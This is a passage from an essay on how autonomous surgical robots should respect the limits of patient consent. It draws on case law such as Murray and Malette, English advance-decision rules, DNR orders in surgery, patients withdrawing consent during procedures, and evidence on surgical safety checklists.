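| Question | What a robot might work out from data | What depends on the patient |
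|---|---|---|
| Does the step fit the original goal? | Whether surgeons usually treat it as part of the operation | What she and her surgeon agreed |
| Is it needed to save life or limb? | Blood loss, blood pressure, signs of dying tissue | Whether she has refused it |
| How risky is it to proceed? | Complication rates in similar patients | Which complications she would most want to avoid |
| How risky is it to wait? | How fast the condition usually progresses, and the risk of a second anaesthetic | Whether she would accept that risk in order to choose for herself |
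| Would waking her provide more information? | Which scans and tests remain to be done | What she would say |
| Does the surgeon know her values? | Only what someone has recorded | The values themselves |
| Is the decision life-altering? | Whether it affects fertility, thinking or movement | What losing these would mean to her |

A robot with good data could assess many of the medical risks, perhaps better than a tired surgeon. It could not tell from a camera image whether a woman of 41 still hopes to have a child. A programmer could have the robot weigh fertility as the average patient would, but this woman may not share the average patient's preferences.

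Asking whether waking the patient would provide more information can lead to the wrong decision. Rosen says that if a surgeon finds cancer, waking the patient allows for further scans and staging (working out how far the cancer has spread). If the surgeon finds a reducible hernia (one that slips back into place), waking her adds only her consent, so Rosen concludes that the surgeon may go ahead with minor repairs. That conclusion seems wrong, at least under the rule in *Murray*, because if only her consent is missing, the surgeon has a reason to stop and get it.

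### Excise, flag or ignore

Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, imagine a Level 4 robot called Jasmine that misses a treatable cancer next to where it is operating. The supervising surgeon isn't involved at the time. Six months later, the patient has weight loss, abdominal pain and bleeding, and the tumour is much larger. Jones is a paediatric surgeon, and Bramstedt heads bioethics at the drug company Roche.

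Jones and Bramstedt also consider a variant in which the robot recognises the lesion as malignant but is uncertain whether to cut it out, flag it to the surgeon or ignore it. They don't work through the three options. They ask developers to give robots a way to alert the surgeon to such uncertainty, as part of a wider argument for keeping a surgeon involved.

If the robot is right that a lump is cancer, removing it immediately would spare the patient a delay and a second operation. But a camera can seldom establish that a lump is cancer, and diagnosis usually requires a laboratory examination of the tissue. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't show that immediate excision is the best treatment, because the patient may need scans or drugs first, or a wider operation by a specialist. And however good the diagnosis, removing the tumour without her consent would repeat the doctor's mistake in *Murray*,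 unless the tumour threatens her before she can wake.

Human surgeons are also tempted to remove what they find. In an account published by MDedge, a surgeon operating on a parathyroid gland in the neck felt a suspicious nodule in the thyroid, a few millimetres wide, that two ultrasounds had not shown. The surgeon thought ignoring it was "certainly a bad choice" and considered talking to the patient's sister and friend in the waiting room, but was certain that nobody would object to removing a small piece of thyroid. That certainty may have been justified, since the surgeon had at least met the patient, but a robot would have much less basis for it.

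The patient's consent limits what the robot may do to her body, but it gives no reason to withhold what the camera has already shown. In the original case, she lost six months because nobody knew about the tumour. A better argument for ignoring some findings is that most odd spots on people's organs are harmless, and reporting all of them would cause needless worry and tests. That is a reason for a surgeon to sort the reports before speaking to the patient, but it doesn't justify letting the robot ignore a lesion that it has classified as malignant.

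Flagging the lesion interrupts the operation briefly and leaves every choice open. A second opinion also seems most useful when something unexpected turns up. Rosen describes a German hospital whose surgeons recorded 872 consultations during operations in the first half of 2008. Most were routine checks at set points, and fewer than 5 percent of those changed anything. The other 19 percent followed complications, unexpected findings or a need to depart from the usual approach. Of these, 28 percent led to minor changes and 35 percent to major ones. The surgeons classified the changes themselves, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap between routine and other consultations is large.

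A robot should flag an unexpected finding while the surgeon can still act on it. If it only stores the image in a file that the surgeon reads the next day, the surgeon has lost the chance to look more closely or call a colleague. If the finding might change whether the operation should continue, as widespread cancer might, the robot should alert the surgeon and pause before its next irreversible step.

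### Is a second anaesthetic a harm?

The best argument for excision is that waiting also burdens the patient. On this view, the *Murray* rule protects her from an unwanted operation but makes an extra one more likely, with another anaesthetic, more pain, more time off work and a new risk of complications, none of which she agreed to either.

A second anaesthetic is a harm, though usually a small one for a healthy patient. It matters most for someone with severe heart failure or lung disease. Rosen argues that when such a patient might not survive another anaesthetic, it may be ethically preferable to complete a necessary but unplanned procedure during the first operation. The law probably allows this, because a delay that would put the patient's life at serious risk is more than inconvenient.

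Suppose the patient would refuse the extra surgery, if asked, with probability *p*. If the surgeon acts now and the patient would have refused, she suffers harm *L*, the loss of something she wanted to keep. If the surgeon waits and the patient would have agreed, she suffers harm *A*, the second operation. Acting now does less expected harm only if *p* × *L* is less than (1 − *p*) × *A*. If losing an ovary unwillingly would be 20 times as bad for the patient as a second operation, *p* has to be below 1 in 21, so the surgeon must be more than 95 percent sure that the patient would agree. If the two harms are equal, being more than 50 percent sure is enough.

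The sum still favours acting now too readily. It treats every patient who would agree as needing the operation, although tests done after the patient wakes may show that the growth is harmless. It also leaves out her interest in making the decision herself. But it omits the harm the disease might do while she waits too, and that could be decisive if the condition worsens quickly. A robot might estimate *A* fairly well from her medical record, but *p* and *L* depend on her.

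Extending the operation carries risks too. PSNet's *Deviation from a preoperative surgical and anaesthetic care plan* (2013) summarises a study of major abdominal surgery in which departures from the agreed plan were associated with more adverse events during surgery. The departures may not have caused these events, since surgeons are more likely to change the plan when an operation is already going badly. Still, the risk of a second operation should be weighed against the risk of extending the first.

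Surgeons usually know before an operation that a patient has severe heart failure. The patients with the strongest reason to avoid a second anaesthetic are therefore often the easiest to ask in advance. Their surgeons can seek consent to deal with a suspicious growth in the same operation if they find one, and record what each patient wants kept.

### What patients say they want

Researchers in New Zealand surveyed 368 patients at clinics preparing them for planned surgery and 331 members of the public recruited through advertisements. They asked whether a surgeon who found something unexpected should treat it during the same operation or wait to discuss it. Before hearing any details, 95 percent favoured treating it without further consultation.

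The researchers then varied the circumstances.

| Situation | Patients | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is not serious or the extra surgery is safe, and acting now avoids another operation | 96% would go ahead | 84% would go ahead |
| Treatment could have serious long-term consequences | 55% would wait | 80% would wait |

When the finding was serious and needed prompt surgery, between 93 and 96 percent wanted the surgeon to go ahead. The patients' median age was 65, compared with 31 in the public group, which may partly explain why the patients were more willing to proceed.

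These answers fit poorly with the strict legal rule, because most people apparently want the convenience that the Supreme Court of India called irrelevant, at least when little can go wrong. But respondents were told as a fact that the finding was serious or the procedure safe, and a surgeon may know neither during an operation. The questions were also about surgeons, not robots, and the patients interviewed at Vanderbilt expected the surgeon to deal with whatever came up.

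New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner's *Unexpected event during surgery, and informed consent* describes a patient who woke to find that both her fallopian tubes had been removed without anyone asking her. She said she would have liked to be woken first so that she could talk to her family, a preference that put her in the minority. She also said that doctors later diagnosed her with post-traumatic stress disorder. The article advises surgeons to discuss foreseeable problems beforehand and, outside an emergency, to obtain consent before further treatment.

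Surgeons may also overestimate how much patients resent an unfinished operation. In another study, interviewers telephoned 45 people who had undergone an uncomplicated keyhole gallbladder removal in the past year. They described a surgeon who saw something suspicious during the same kind of operation, stopped, and transferred the patient to a specialist. Over 95 percent were satisfied that the surgeon had stopped, and 69 percent were satisfied with the transfer. However, the interviewers presented stopping as a matter of safety, and these patients' operations had gone well, so someone who actually woke with her gallbladder still in place might be less understanding.

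Surgeons' habits are a poor guide for robots. The New Zealand researchers also sent scenarios to about 450 surgeons and trainees, and 151 replied. With no consent to extra procedures, 31 percent would still have performed low-risk surgery solely for the patient's convenience. A robot that learned by imitation, as SRT-H did, could learn that habit without anyone intending it. When the scenarios included general written consent, the share of all decisions in favour of proceeding rose from 31 to 61 percent. A robot trained on operations done under broad consent forms could therefore be too ready to proceed when a patient had signed a narrow one.

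### The growth on the ovary

Suppose the robot has clipped the cystic duct and artery of the woman with gallstones, and the camera then shows the odd-looking growth on her ovary. Removing the ovary would not serve the goal of her operation or save her life. It could affect her fertility, and because surgeons can seldom tell by looking whether such a growth is cancer, she might lose a healthy ovary. A short wait for a scan and blood tests would probably add little risk and could change the treatment completely. The surgeon also does not know what she would choose. Rosen writes that, outside a true emergency, even a designated surrogate often lacks the authority to make certain decisions, including those involving the loss of reproductive capability, so the surgeon should not settle the matter by phoning her husband.

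The NHS England form lists tissue samples among possible additional procedures, but that entry is weak justification for a biopsy of an ovary if the surgeon never discussed sampling it. A biopsy also isn't necessarily safer than a larger procedure, because cutting into a cancerous cyst can spill its contents into the abdomen.

The robot should therefore leave the growth alone and show it to the surgeon, who can look at it from several angles, take photographs and perhaps ask a gynaecologist to come and see it. The robot should then finish removing the gallbladder unless the surgeon sees a reason not to, because stopping now would leave the organ in place with its duct and artery clipped shut. The surgeon can tell the woman about the growth when she is awake enough to follow the conversation.

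If the ovary has instead twisted and cut off its own blood supply, it may die before she wakes. Waiting could then take away the choice it is meant to protect. The surgeon would have good reason to untwist the ovary at once, which may save it. The case for removing it would be much weaker, unless leaving it in would endanger her before anyone could ask for her consent.

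## Refusals, advance directives and withdrawal of consent

The case of the twisted ovary would be different if the woman with gallstones had told her surgeon that she wanted to keep both ovaries whatever happened, because she would already have refused to have it removed.

A surgeon or a robot considering a further step needs to know whether the patient has permitted it, never discussed it, or refused it.

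| What the patient has decided | Example | If the step is merely useful | If her life depends on it and nobody can ask her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | A fourth clip on the cystic duct | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Never discussed | Removing part of an organ that has started to bleed | Wait and ask | Go ahead if it is necessary |
| Refused | A blood transfusion | Do not | Do not, if the refusal is valid and covers this situation |

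The emergency exception covers only steps that the patient never discussed, because it does not apply if anyone knows of a refusal. A robot that only checks steps against a list of permitted actions would not distinguish a step she refused from one she never discussed. It might let her die by withholding a treatment she would have accepted, or save her with one she had refused.

### The card in the purse

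On 30 June 1979 an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, 57, unconscious to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, after a car crash that killed her husband. David Shulman, a family doctor on duty in the emergency department, found her bleeding heavily from head and face injuries and gave her fluids. A nurse then found a card in her purse, printed in French and signed, but not dated or witnessed. In it she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and requested that she be given no blood "under any circumstances". She also stated that she fully realised the implications and had no objection to alternatives such as saline.

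Malette's blood pressure then dropped sharply, and Shulman transfused her himself. About three hours later her daughter arrived, objected strongly and signed a document forbidding transfusion, but he continued the transfusions. Malette recovered well and sued him. The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and might well have saved her life, but awarded her $20,000 for battery.

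The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award. Without the card, Shulman could have relied on the emergency exception. But that exception is based on the assumption that the patient would want the treatment, and Malette had refused it. Justice Robins, writing for the court, held that a doctor is no freer to ignore instructions given in advance than instructions given during the emergency.

Shulman had wondered whether Malette had since left her faith, had signed under pressure from her family, had not understood the risks, or would have changed her mind on hearing that she might die. Robins treated these doubts as speculation, because nothing about Malette herself supported them and she was still carrying the card. Real evidence that the card did not express her wishes would have entitled Shulman to treat her like any other emergency patient. Robins also held that a doctor who honours such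 a card is not liable if the patient dies.

The case was unusually clear because Malette had ruled out a single, well-known treatment for a religious reason that Shulman knew about. A patient who writes "no heroic measures" tells her surgeon much less about what she is refusing and why.

### Advance decisions in England and Wales

Sections 24 to 26 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* set out when a refusal made in advance, which the Act calls an advance decision, is binding. The patient must be at least 18 and have capacity when she makes it. She must specify the treatment she refuses, and she can limit the refusal to particular circumstances. She can use everyday language, and the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of "tummy" for stomach.

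An advance decision is binding only if it is valid and applicable. Under section 25, it is not valid if the patient withdrew it while she had capacity, which she can do by any means, including aloud. It is also invalid if she later gave someone formal authority, through a lasting power of attorney, to decide about the same treatment for her, or if she has done anything else clearly inconsistent with it. The official notes mention a former Jehovah's Witness as an example of such inconsistency.

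The decision doesn't apply while she can still decide for herself, or if the treatment or circumstances are not the ones she specified. It also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something she did not anticipate has happened and would have changed her decision. If the treatment is needed to keep her alive, the refusal must also be in writing, signed and witnessed, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk.

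Under section 26, reproduced in Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s26*, a decision that meets all these conditions has the same effect as if she had refused when the question arose. A doctor is not liable for treating her unless satisfied that such a decision exists, and is not liable for withholding treatment if they reasonably believe that one exists.

Malette's card would probably not bind an English doctor today, because nobody witnessed it. The discussion paper *Advance Decisions* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) warns that a court may override apparently clear and strongly held views if the person did not follow the procedure. Doctors would still have to consider the card as evidence of her wishes when working out her best interests.

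The formalities could also matter before planned surgery. Suppose a patient in England tells her surgeon at the clinic that she will not accept blood. She will be under anaesthetic when the surgeon has to decide whether to give it, so her refusal looks like an advance decision, and a spoken one might not bind the surgeon if she needed blood to survive. She could argue that she consented only to an operation without blood, and a court might give that great weight. The surgeon can avoid the dispute by asking her to sign a witnessed statement that mentions the risk to her life.

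### Do-not-resuscitate orders in surgery

Some patients come to surgery with a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, an instruction not to try to revive them if their heart or breathing stops. They can still have good reasons to want an operation. The American College of Surgeons' *Statement on Advance Directives by Patients* (2014) mentions surgery for a blocked bowel in someone with advanced cancer, and amputation to relieve pain.

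A do-not-resuscitate order is hard to apply during anaesthesia, which involves many of the same measures as resuscitation. Anaesthetists routinely put a tube into the windpipe, ventilate the lungs and give drugs that support the blood pressure. The University of Washington's *Do Not Resuscitate during Anesthesia and Urgent Procedures* notes a common suggestion that chest compressions should mark the boundary between the two, since they are unusual even in an operating room.

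Kusterbeck (2024) recounts in *Ethical Considerations with DNR Orders and Anesthesia Care* that doctors traditionally suspended DNR orders automatically for the length of the operation. This has some merit because surgery and anaesthesia can themselves stop the heart, often for a reason the anaesthetist can correct, and a patient who refused resuscitation at the end of a long illness may not have had that in mind. But automatic suspension relies on a guess about what most patients would want and imposes it on the others as well. Rivet, a clinician, observes in *Ethical Considerations if Patient Undergoing Surgery or Invasive Procedures Has DNR Order* that a patient may want planned surgery that extends her life and still not want to be revived after an unexpected event.

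The College of Surgeons objects that automatic cancellation shuts the patient out of the decision. It also rejects automatic enforcement, because a patient who has not heard about the new risks of surgery and anaesthesia may not know what she is refusing. It recommends "required reconsideration", in which the patient or her surrogate discusses the order with her doctors before the operation and then suspends, keeps or changes it. The surgeon has to record the result, explain it to the team, and if necessary replace anyone who cannot in conscience follow it. If an emergency leaves no time to talk, the surgeon must judge what the patient would wish.

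The American Society of Anesthesiologists similarly opposes automatic reversal of do-not-resuscitate orders and wants decisions to follow the patient's priorities and clinical circumstances, according to *Reviewing Ethical Guidelines for the Care of Patients with Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders* (Allen, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024). *DNR in the OR* (1999) criticised the society's original guidelines for not telling anaesthetists how to counsel patients or document what they decided. *DNARs Can Lead to Conflict, Confusion* (McCartney, 2023), published in the College's *Bulletin*, found that hospitals had still not universally adopted the guidance.

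How a patient changes her do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order for surgery would affect how easily a robot could follow it. She might list procedures, accepting drugs and a breathing tube but not chest compressions, and a robot could follow this list. Or she might state a goal, such as correcting anything quickly reversible but not leaving her dependent on a ventilator. A goal is often closer to what she cares about, but applying it requires someone to predict how well she will recover. Ordinary surgery continues under either version. If the cystic artery is bleeding and her blood pressure is falling, clipping the artery is not resuscitation, and a robot that failed to clip it because of a DNR order would be making a serious mistake.

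### Bleeding after refusing blood

Suppose a patient's refusal of transfusion binds everyone, and the robot cannot control a bleed. She has refused only blood, so the team should do everything else it can to save her, including opening her abdomen.

A patient's refusal of blood should change how the robot behaves, even though the anaesthetist is normally the one who gives blood. Other patients can lose a litre or two and have it replaced, so their surgeon can spend a few minutes trying to stop the bleeding through the small cuts. The surgeon should be readier to convert to open surgery when the patient has refused blood. A robot that learned from operations on patients who accepted blood would tend to call for help too late for her.

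If nothing works, the surgeon must let her die without a transfusion. This is especially hard to accept if the robot caused the bleeding, and a hospital that fears a negligence claim would have its own reasons to want her to survive. But she decided what may enter her body, and that decision stands regardless of who caused the injury. Robins's protection for doctors who honour a refusal wouldn't excuse a hospital that carelessly caused the bleeding.

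### A refusal without a warning

Suppose a patient accepts blood transfusions but has refused open surgery because she dreads a large scar. Her surgeon wrote "declines conversion" on the form and never told her that she might die as a result. During the operation she starts to bleed, and only open surgery will save her.

*Malette* doesn't settle this case. Shulman argued that only an informed refusal could bind him, but the trial judge held that the right to refuse does not depend on understanding the risks. The appeal court found it unnecessary to decide the point because Shulman had never had a chance to warn Malette, whereas our patient's surgeon did have a chance to warn the patient.

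There is a good reason to side with the trial judge. Surgeons have to inform patients before operating because they are about to cut into them. That reason doesn't apply when a patient refuses surgery, so the patient shouldn't have to show that the refusal was informed. If only informed refusals counted, a surgeon could invalidate a refusal by explaining its consequences badly.

It is still unclear what she refused. If she said that she would rather keep her gallbladder than have a big scar, she was choosing between two ways of living with gallstones, but if she said "don't open me up, even if I'm dying", she was accepting that she might die. A surgeon who remembers that they talked only about scars has evidence of what this patient meant, which Shulman never had about Malette, and by Robins's reasoning may treat her. In England, the refusal would not bind the surgeon in either case unless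 the patient had signed the statement about risk to life.

The surgeon should therefore open her abdomen, and may later have to answer for the missing warning. If she did say "even if I'm dying", the surgeon should not open it. The words "declines conversion" could have been written after either conversation, so a robot with only the form should call the surgeon and keep pressure on the bleeding.

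### When the record is unclear

An unticked blood transfusion line on an NHS consent form may mean that the patient refused blood or that the surgeon thought transfusion too unlikely to mention.

The American Medical Association's *Orders Not to Attempt Resuscitation (DNAR)* addresses a similar gap. If a patient's heart stops and her record contains no order, staff should attempt resuscitation if it is medically appropriate, and should stop if they then learn that she would not have wanted it. Section 26 of the English Act also favours treatment, since a doctor is not liable for giving it unless satisfied that a binding refusal exists.

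Treating a patient against her will can, in the patient's eyes, do irreversible harm. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that accepting blood forfeits their hope of resurrection and eternal salvation, which damages could not restore. The usual argument for erring towards life, that death is irreversible while a patient treated against her will can still complain, understates this harm.

An engineer might try to weigh the two errors. Let *q* be the probability that a recorded refusal is what the patient really wants. Let *D* be the harm of letting someone die who would have accepted treatment, and *V* the harm of treating someone who meant her refusal. Treating does less expected harm than withholding treatment if (1 − *q*) × *D* is greater than *q* × *V*. If *D* is ten times *V*, the robot should treat whenever *q* is below 10/11, or about 91 percent. Suppose one in ten patients who refuse a treatment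 would change their minds when dying. If nothing more is known about any of them, *q* is 90 percent for each, and the robot would override every refusal, including Malette's.

The calculation is wrong because it uses a statistic about other patients to override this patient's decision. *Malette* rules this out by requiring evidence about the patient herself. Doctors should err towards preserving life when they don't know whether she refused, or whether her refusal covers what has happened. When she has clearly refused this treatment in this situation, and the only doubt is that people sometimes change their minds, doctors should follow her refusal.

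If the line on the form is blank and the patient needs blood to survive, the anaesthetist should give it while someone searches the notes and telephones her family. The family would be asked what she had decided, not asked to decide for her. Robins likewise treated a daughter's objection only as confirmation of her mother's wishes.

### When an awake patient says stop

Some patients are awake during surgery. The robot that harvests hair follicles usually works on people under local anaesthetic, and stroke patients may be conscious while a doctor removes the clot. A patient with capacity can withdraw her consent partway through, but American courts have made it hard to prove that she did.

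In August 2011 Donna Zaleskas, who was dying of cancer, had X-rays at a Boston hospital for severe leg pain. The lead technologist had promised her family that he would stop if the pain became too much. Her sister and mother, outside the door, heard her pleading, and her sister wrote in an email that night that Donna had begged the staff to stop. The technologist denied that she had asked. He told the family that he had ended the examination after five images, but there was evidence that the staff took all six.

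In *Zaleskas v. Brigham and Women's Hospital* (2020), the Massachusetts Appeals Court let the family's battery claim go ahead. It adopted a two-part test from a Georgia case, *Mims v. Boland*. The patient's words or actions must "leave no room for doubt" that she has withdrawn consent, and it must be medically feasible to stop without harming her. Complaints of pain are not enough to withdraw consent, but a jury could find that saying "stop", or words to that effect, is enough.

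That is a test for holding someone liable afterwards, and it would be a bad rule for when a robot should pause. A pause usually takes a few seconds, whereas a robot that waited until there was no room for doubt would keep cutting during most of the cries that turned out to be real objections. It should pause at anything that might be an objection, including a patient pulling her arm away, and let the surgeon ask what she means. English guidance from 2009, quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *Connolly v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, similarly advises human staff to stop if at all possible, find out what is wrong and explain what will happen if they don't finish. Under the guidance, reassurance may be enough if the apparent objection is only a cry of pain.

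Sedation complicates the withdrawal of consent. Mrs Connolly, 52, was having an angiogram, an X-ray examination of the arteries, when doctors found a life-threatening blockage and went on to treat it. She later claimed that she had withdrawn her consent. The judge found that the drugs had left her without the capacity to withdraw it, and that stopping would have killed her. The danger of stopping is the stronger reason, because if sedation alone were enough, the drugs that make a procedure bearable would also take away the patient's power to end it. According to the barristers' summary, the judge also rejected the claim partly because she had not shown that she had capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the Mental Capacity Act's presumption that adults have it.

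Doctors may restart a stopped procedure if the patient consents again. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ciarlariello et al. v. Schacter et al* (1993), a woman having a second angiogram of her brain began to hyperventilate and asked the doctors to stop. They later resumed, and she became paralysed in all four limbs. Her estate lost the lawsuit because she had given informed consent to resuming. The court held that before restarting, doctors must tell the patient about any material change in the risks, or in anything else that could affect her decision whether to continue.

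The Canadian court allows doctors to continue after a patient withdraws consent if stopping would "seriously endanger" her. The English guidance says they may be entitled to continue if stopping would put her life at risk, but only until the risk has passed. This is compatible with *Malette*, under which a patient may refuse treatment even if she will die, if the doctor continues only because there is no time to find out whether she understands what stopping would do. If she does understand and still says stop, she has refused, and the danger to her life no longer justifies continuing.

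When a patient withdraws consent during surgery, freezing in place may be the wrong response for a robot because stopping partway can be dangerous. If the robot has cut an artery but not yet clipped it, it should place the clip. If it has a wire in an artery of the brain, someone may have to pull the wire out slowly. Any further movement should serve to make the patient safe, not to finish the operation.

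A knee replacement shows how hard that can be to apply. Suppose the patient is awake under a spinal anaesthetic and says stop when the robot has milled away half of the joint surface. The robot can lift its cutter immediately, and pausing for a few minutes while the surgeon talks to her will do no harm. But if the surgeon then closes the wound, she will have a knee she can't walk on. Under the Georgia test, the surgeon could argue that stopping there would damage her health, and so finish the operation. The English guidance does not allow this, because a ruined knee does not threaten her life. The English version is better for a patient who can still think clearly. The surgeon should tell her what an unfinished knee would mean, offer to give more pain relief or complete the work by hand, and fit the implant only if she agrees.

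## Operating-room safety rules and how they differ from consent limits

A surgeon has to respect a patient's refusal even when overriding it would benefit her. Most other rules in an operating room are more flexible, because they exist to protect her health. For example, a nurse counts the swabs before the surgeon closes the abdomen, since one left inside could cause an infection. If the patient's heart stops just before the count, the team may skip it, revive her and look for swabs with an X-ray later, because this protects her health better than stopping to count.

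A consent limit protects the patient's authority over her own body, and a benefit to her is not enough to justify crossing it. In *Murray v McMurchy*, a doctor sterilised a woman to spare her a dangerous pregnancy, and she still won her claim. Even the emergency exception does not override a known refusal.

A patient can lift a consent limit by agreeing to more, but operating-room safety rules are not hers to lift. For example, a surgeon should not skip washing because the patient is in a hurry.

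### A missing needle

Usually the team can respect both the safety rules and the limits of consent, because consent permits an operation without requiring it. The woman with gallstones has agreed to let the robot cut her cystic duct, but surgeons commonly follow a rule against cutting until they have clearly identified both the duct and the artery. If they can't, they leave the duct alone, which doesn't override her consent.

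A safety rule conflicts with a patient's consent when it requires something she has forbidden. Suppose she has told her surgeon that she will accept open surgery only to save her life, and that she understands this could leave a problem untreated. Near the end of the operation, a few millimetres of a needle's tip break off and slip between two loops of bowel, and the surgeon can't find the fragment with the camera. The hospital's rule is to recover every needle before closing, and the only way left to do that is to open her abdomen.

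A fragment that small will probably never harm her, though the surgeon may think she would be slightly better off without it. The surgeon should close the wounds, tell her about the fragment once she is awake, and offer to remove it. The surgeon should not follow the safety rule, even if doing so would be better for her health, because she has already decided against the operation it calls for.

The robot should rule out the actions the patient has refused before it compares the others for safety. If it weighed expected harms instead, it would open her abdomen whenever leaving the fragment inside seemed more harmful than the incision. If its engineers had ranked safety rules above permissions, it would open her abdomen every time.

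If a robot treated unwanted surgery as one more harm, with a very large fixed penalty, a large enough medical benefit would still outweigh the penalty, and the robot would operate despite the patient's refusal. The penalty would also have to apply when the surgery did her no harm, since operating on her against her will can still be battery.

### The checks before the first cut

Some safety rules exist partly to enforce consent limits. The best known is the World Health Organization's 2008 Surgical Safety Checklist, which has 19 items divided among three pauses.

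| Pause | When | What the team confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before anaesthesia | The patient confirms who she is, the site, the procedure and her consent. Staff check the mark on her skin, the anaesthetic equipment, her allergies, her airway and the risk of heavy bleeding. |
| Time out | Before the first cut | Everyone gives their name and role. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse confirm the patient, site and procedure aloud, then go over antibiotics, scans and the problems they expect. |
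| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | The nurse confirms which procedure the surgeon performed, the counts, the labels on any samples and any equipment faults. The team discusses her recovery. |

Many American hospitals also follow the Universal Protocol, introduced in 2004 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. First, staff check that the documents, including the signed consent form, match the patient and the planned procedure. Then someone, normally the person who will operate, marks the site on the patient's skin, with the patient's help if possible. Finally, the whole team stops just before the first cut and agrees on the patient, the site and the procedure. If a different person then performs a second procedure, the team has to stop and agree again.

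The WHO checklist covers consent only at the first pause, while the patient can still answer. This is the best time to ask her, but the checklist does not require the team to revisit consent if the plan changes. Under WHO's manual, the nurse confirms at the end exactly what the surgeon did, because the procedure may have changed or expanded during the operation. By then it is too late to ask whether the patient had agreed to an extension, so the team can only record it.

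The manual also allows a team to skip the patient's confirmation in an emergency, if everyone understands why. That makes the check a safety rule, even though it concerns consent. Skipping it does not remove the limits of the patient's consent. If a patient refused blood before losing consciousness, her refusal still binds a team that knows of it, even if no one went through the checklist.

### Wrong-site surgery and the evidence on checklists

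American hospitals reported 127 "wrong surgeries" to the Joint Commission in 2024, up from 112 in 2023. The category includes operations on the wrong patient or body part, and operations other than the one planned. Reporting is mostly voluntary, so the true number is probably higher, and the rise may only mean that hospitals reported a larger share of cases.

Kwaan, Studdert and colleagues (2006), in *Incidence, Patterns, and Prevention of Wrong-Site Surgery*, used the records of a malpractice insurer in Massachusetts to estimate how often wrong-site surgery occurs. They found 25 cases among about 2.8 million non-spinal operations, or one in 113,000. They had medical records for 13 of the cases and judged that the Universal Protocol might have prevented eight. A team that checks the documents carefully can still operate on the wrong side if the documents are wrong.

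The checklist's reputation rests largely on a study of eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 percent. The study had no separate comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals could explain some of the fall.

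A much larger study from Canada found almost no effect. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, which chance could easily explain, and complications barely changed. Critics replied that many teams had probably ticked the boxes without having the discussions the checklist calls for, since the province required hospitals to report that they used it.

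In the best-designed of the three studies, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, to compare departments already using it with those still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. Taken together, the three studies probably mean that the checklist helps when a team uses it properly, and that ordering teams to use it may achieve little.

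The three studies don't establish that checklists prevent wrong-site surgery, because it is too rare for studies of this size to detect a change. At the Massachusetts rate, even the Ontario study would be expected to include only about one case before the checklist and one after it. The studies counted deaths and complications, so an operation that went beyond the patient's consent would have counted as a success if the patient recovered well.

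### What a robot should check for itself

No standard procedure calls for an autonomous robot to take part in the time-out, but it could do the same checks as the human team. It could scan the patient's wristband and match her identity to its stored plan. It could also compare the planned procedure with her consent form, and her anatomy on camera with her scans. It should check two more things that matter little with an ordinary instrument: whether she agreed to the level of autonomy in use, and whether the supervising surgeon she was promised is present.

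These checks are only useful if the robot goes back to the original records. If a clerk enters "left kidney" instead of "right kidney" in the hospital's schedule, and the robot's plan comes from that schedule, the two will match despite the mistake. Comparing the plan with the signed form and the scan might reveal it.

A robot cannot check whether the patient understood the surgeon's explanation or agreed freely. The surgeon is responsible for that. A green light reading "consent verified" could do harm if the team took it to mean more than that two records matched.

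If a check fails before the first cut, the robot should not start, and it should show which items disagree. Someone should then resolve the difference by checking the original documents or asking the patient. She can answer only while awake, which is a good reason to run the robot's checks at the first pause, before she is asleep, and to repeat at the second only those whose results may have changed.

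Most of these alarms would be false. If the robot wrongly reported a mismatch in one operation in a thousand, there would be about 113 false alarms for every wrong-site operation at the Massachusetts rate. At two minutes each, they would add less than four hours of delay in total, which is small compared with the harm of removing a healthy kidney. As with emergency alarms, staff might get used to dismissing them, so the robot should require staff to correct the record or give a reason, rather than let them simply dismiss the warning.

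The Universal Protocol's second time-out could be a model for handling changes of plan during surgery. When the robot proposes a step outside the planned procedure, the team could stop and compare it with what the patient agreed to, unless the delay would endanger her. The same pause makes sense when the surgeon hands part of an operation to the robot, because the operator has changed.

### The harms that device standards count

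Manufacturers of medical devices assess risk under an international standard, ISO 14971. The standard measures risk by the probability and severity of harm (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Manufacturers identify what could go wrong, estimate the risk, reduce it and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To reduce a risk, they should first try to design it out, then add protections such as alarms or barriers, and only then rely on warnings and training. They keep collecting information once the device is in use.

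ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. If a robot removed a healthy appendix without permission and the patient recovered well, a manufacturer using this definition would find little harm to her health beyond a small wound. If she was badly distressed, the manufacturer could count the distress as harm to her mental health, but would still not count the missing permission itself.

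The standard also lets a manufacturer justify a remaining risk by showing that the medical benefit outweighs it. This is a sensible way to treat the risk that a saw will slip, but not the risk that a robot will exceed a patient's consent, because the benefit of extra surgery doesn't justify performing it without consent.

A second document, IEC TR 60601-4-1, deals with autonomy directly. As a technical report, it gives guidance but imposes no requirements. It divides the work of a machine or its operator into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. This division is more useful for consent than a single grade of autonomy. A robot that mills bone to an approved plan carries out much of the work but selects very little. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, selected its next task from a fixed list. The risk of exceeding a patient's consent depends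 mainly on which options a machine can generate and select, however skilfully it carries them out.

### Why freezing may not be safe

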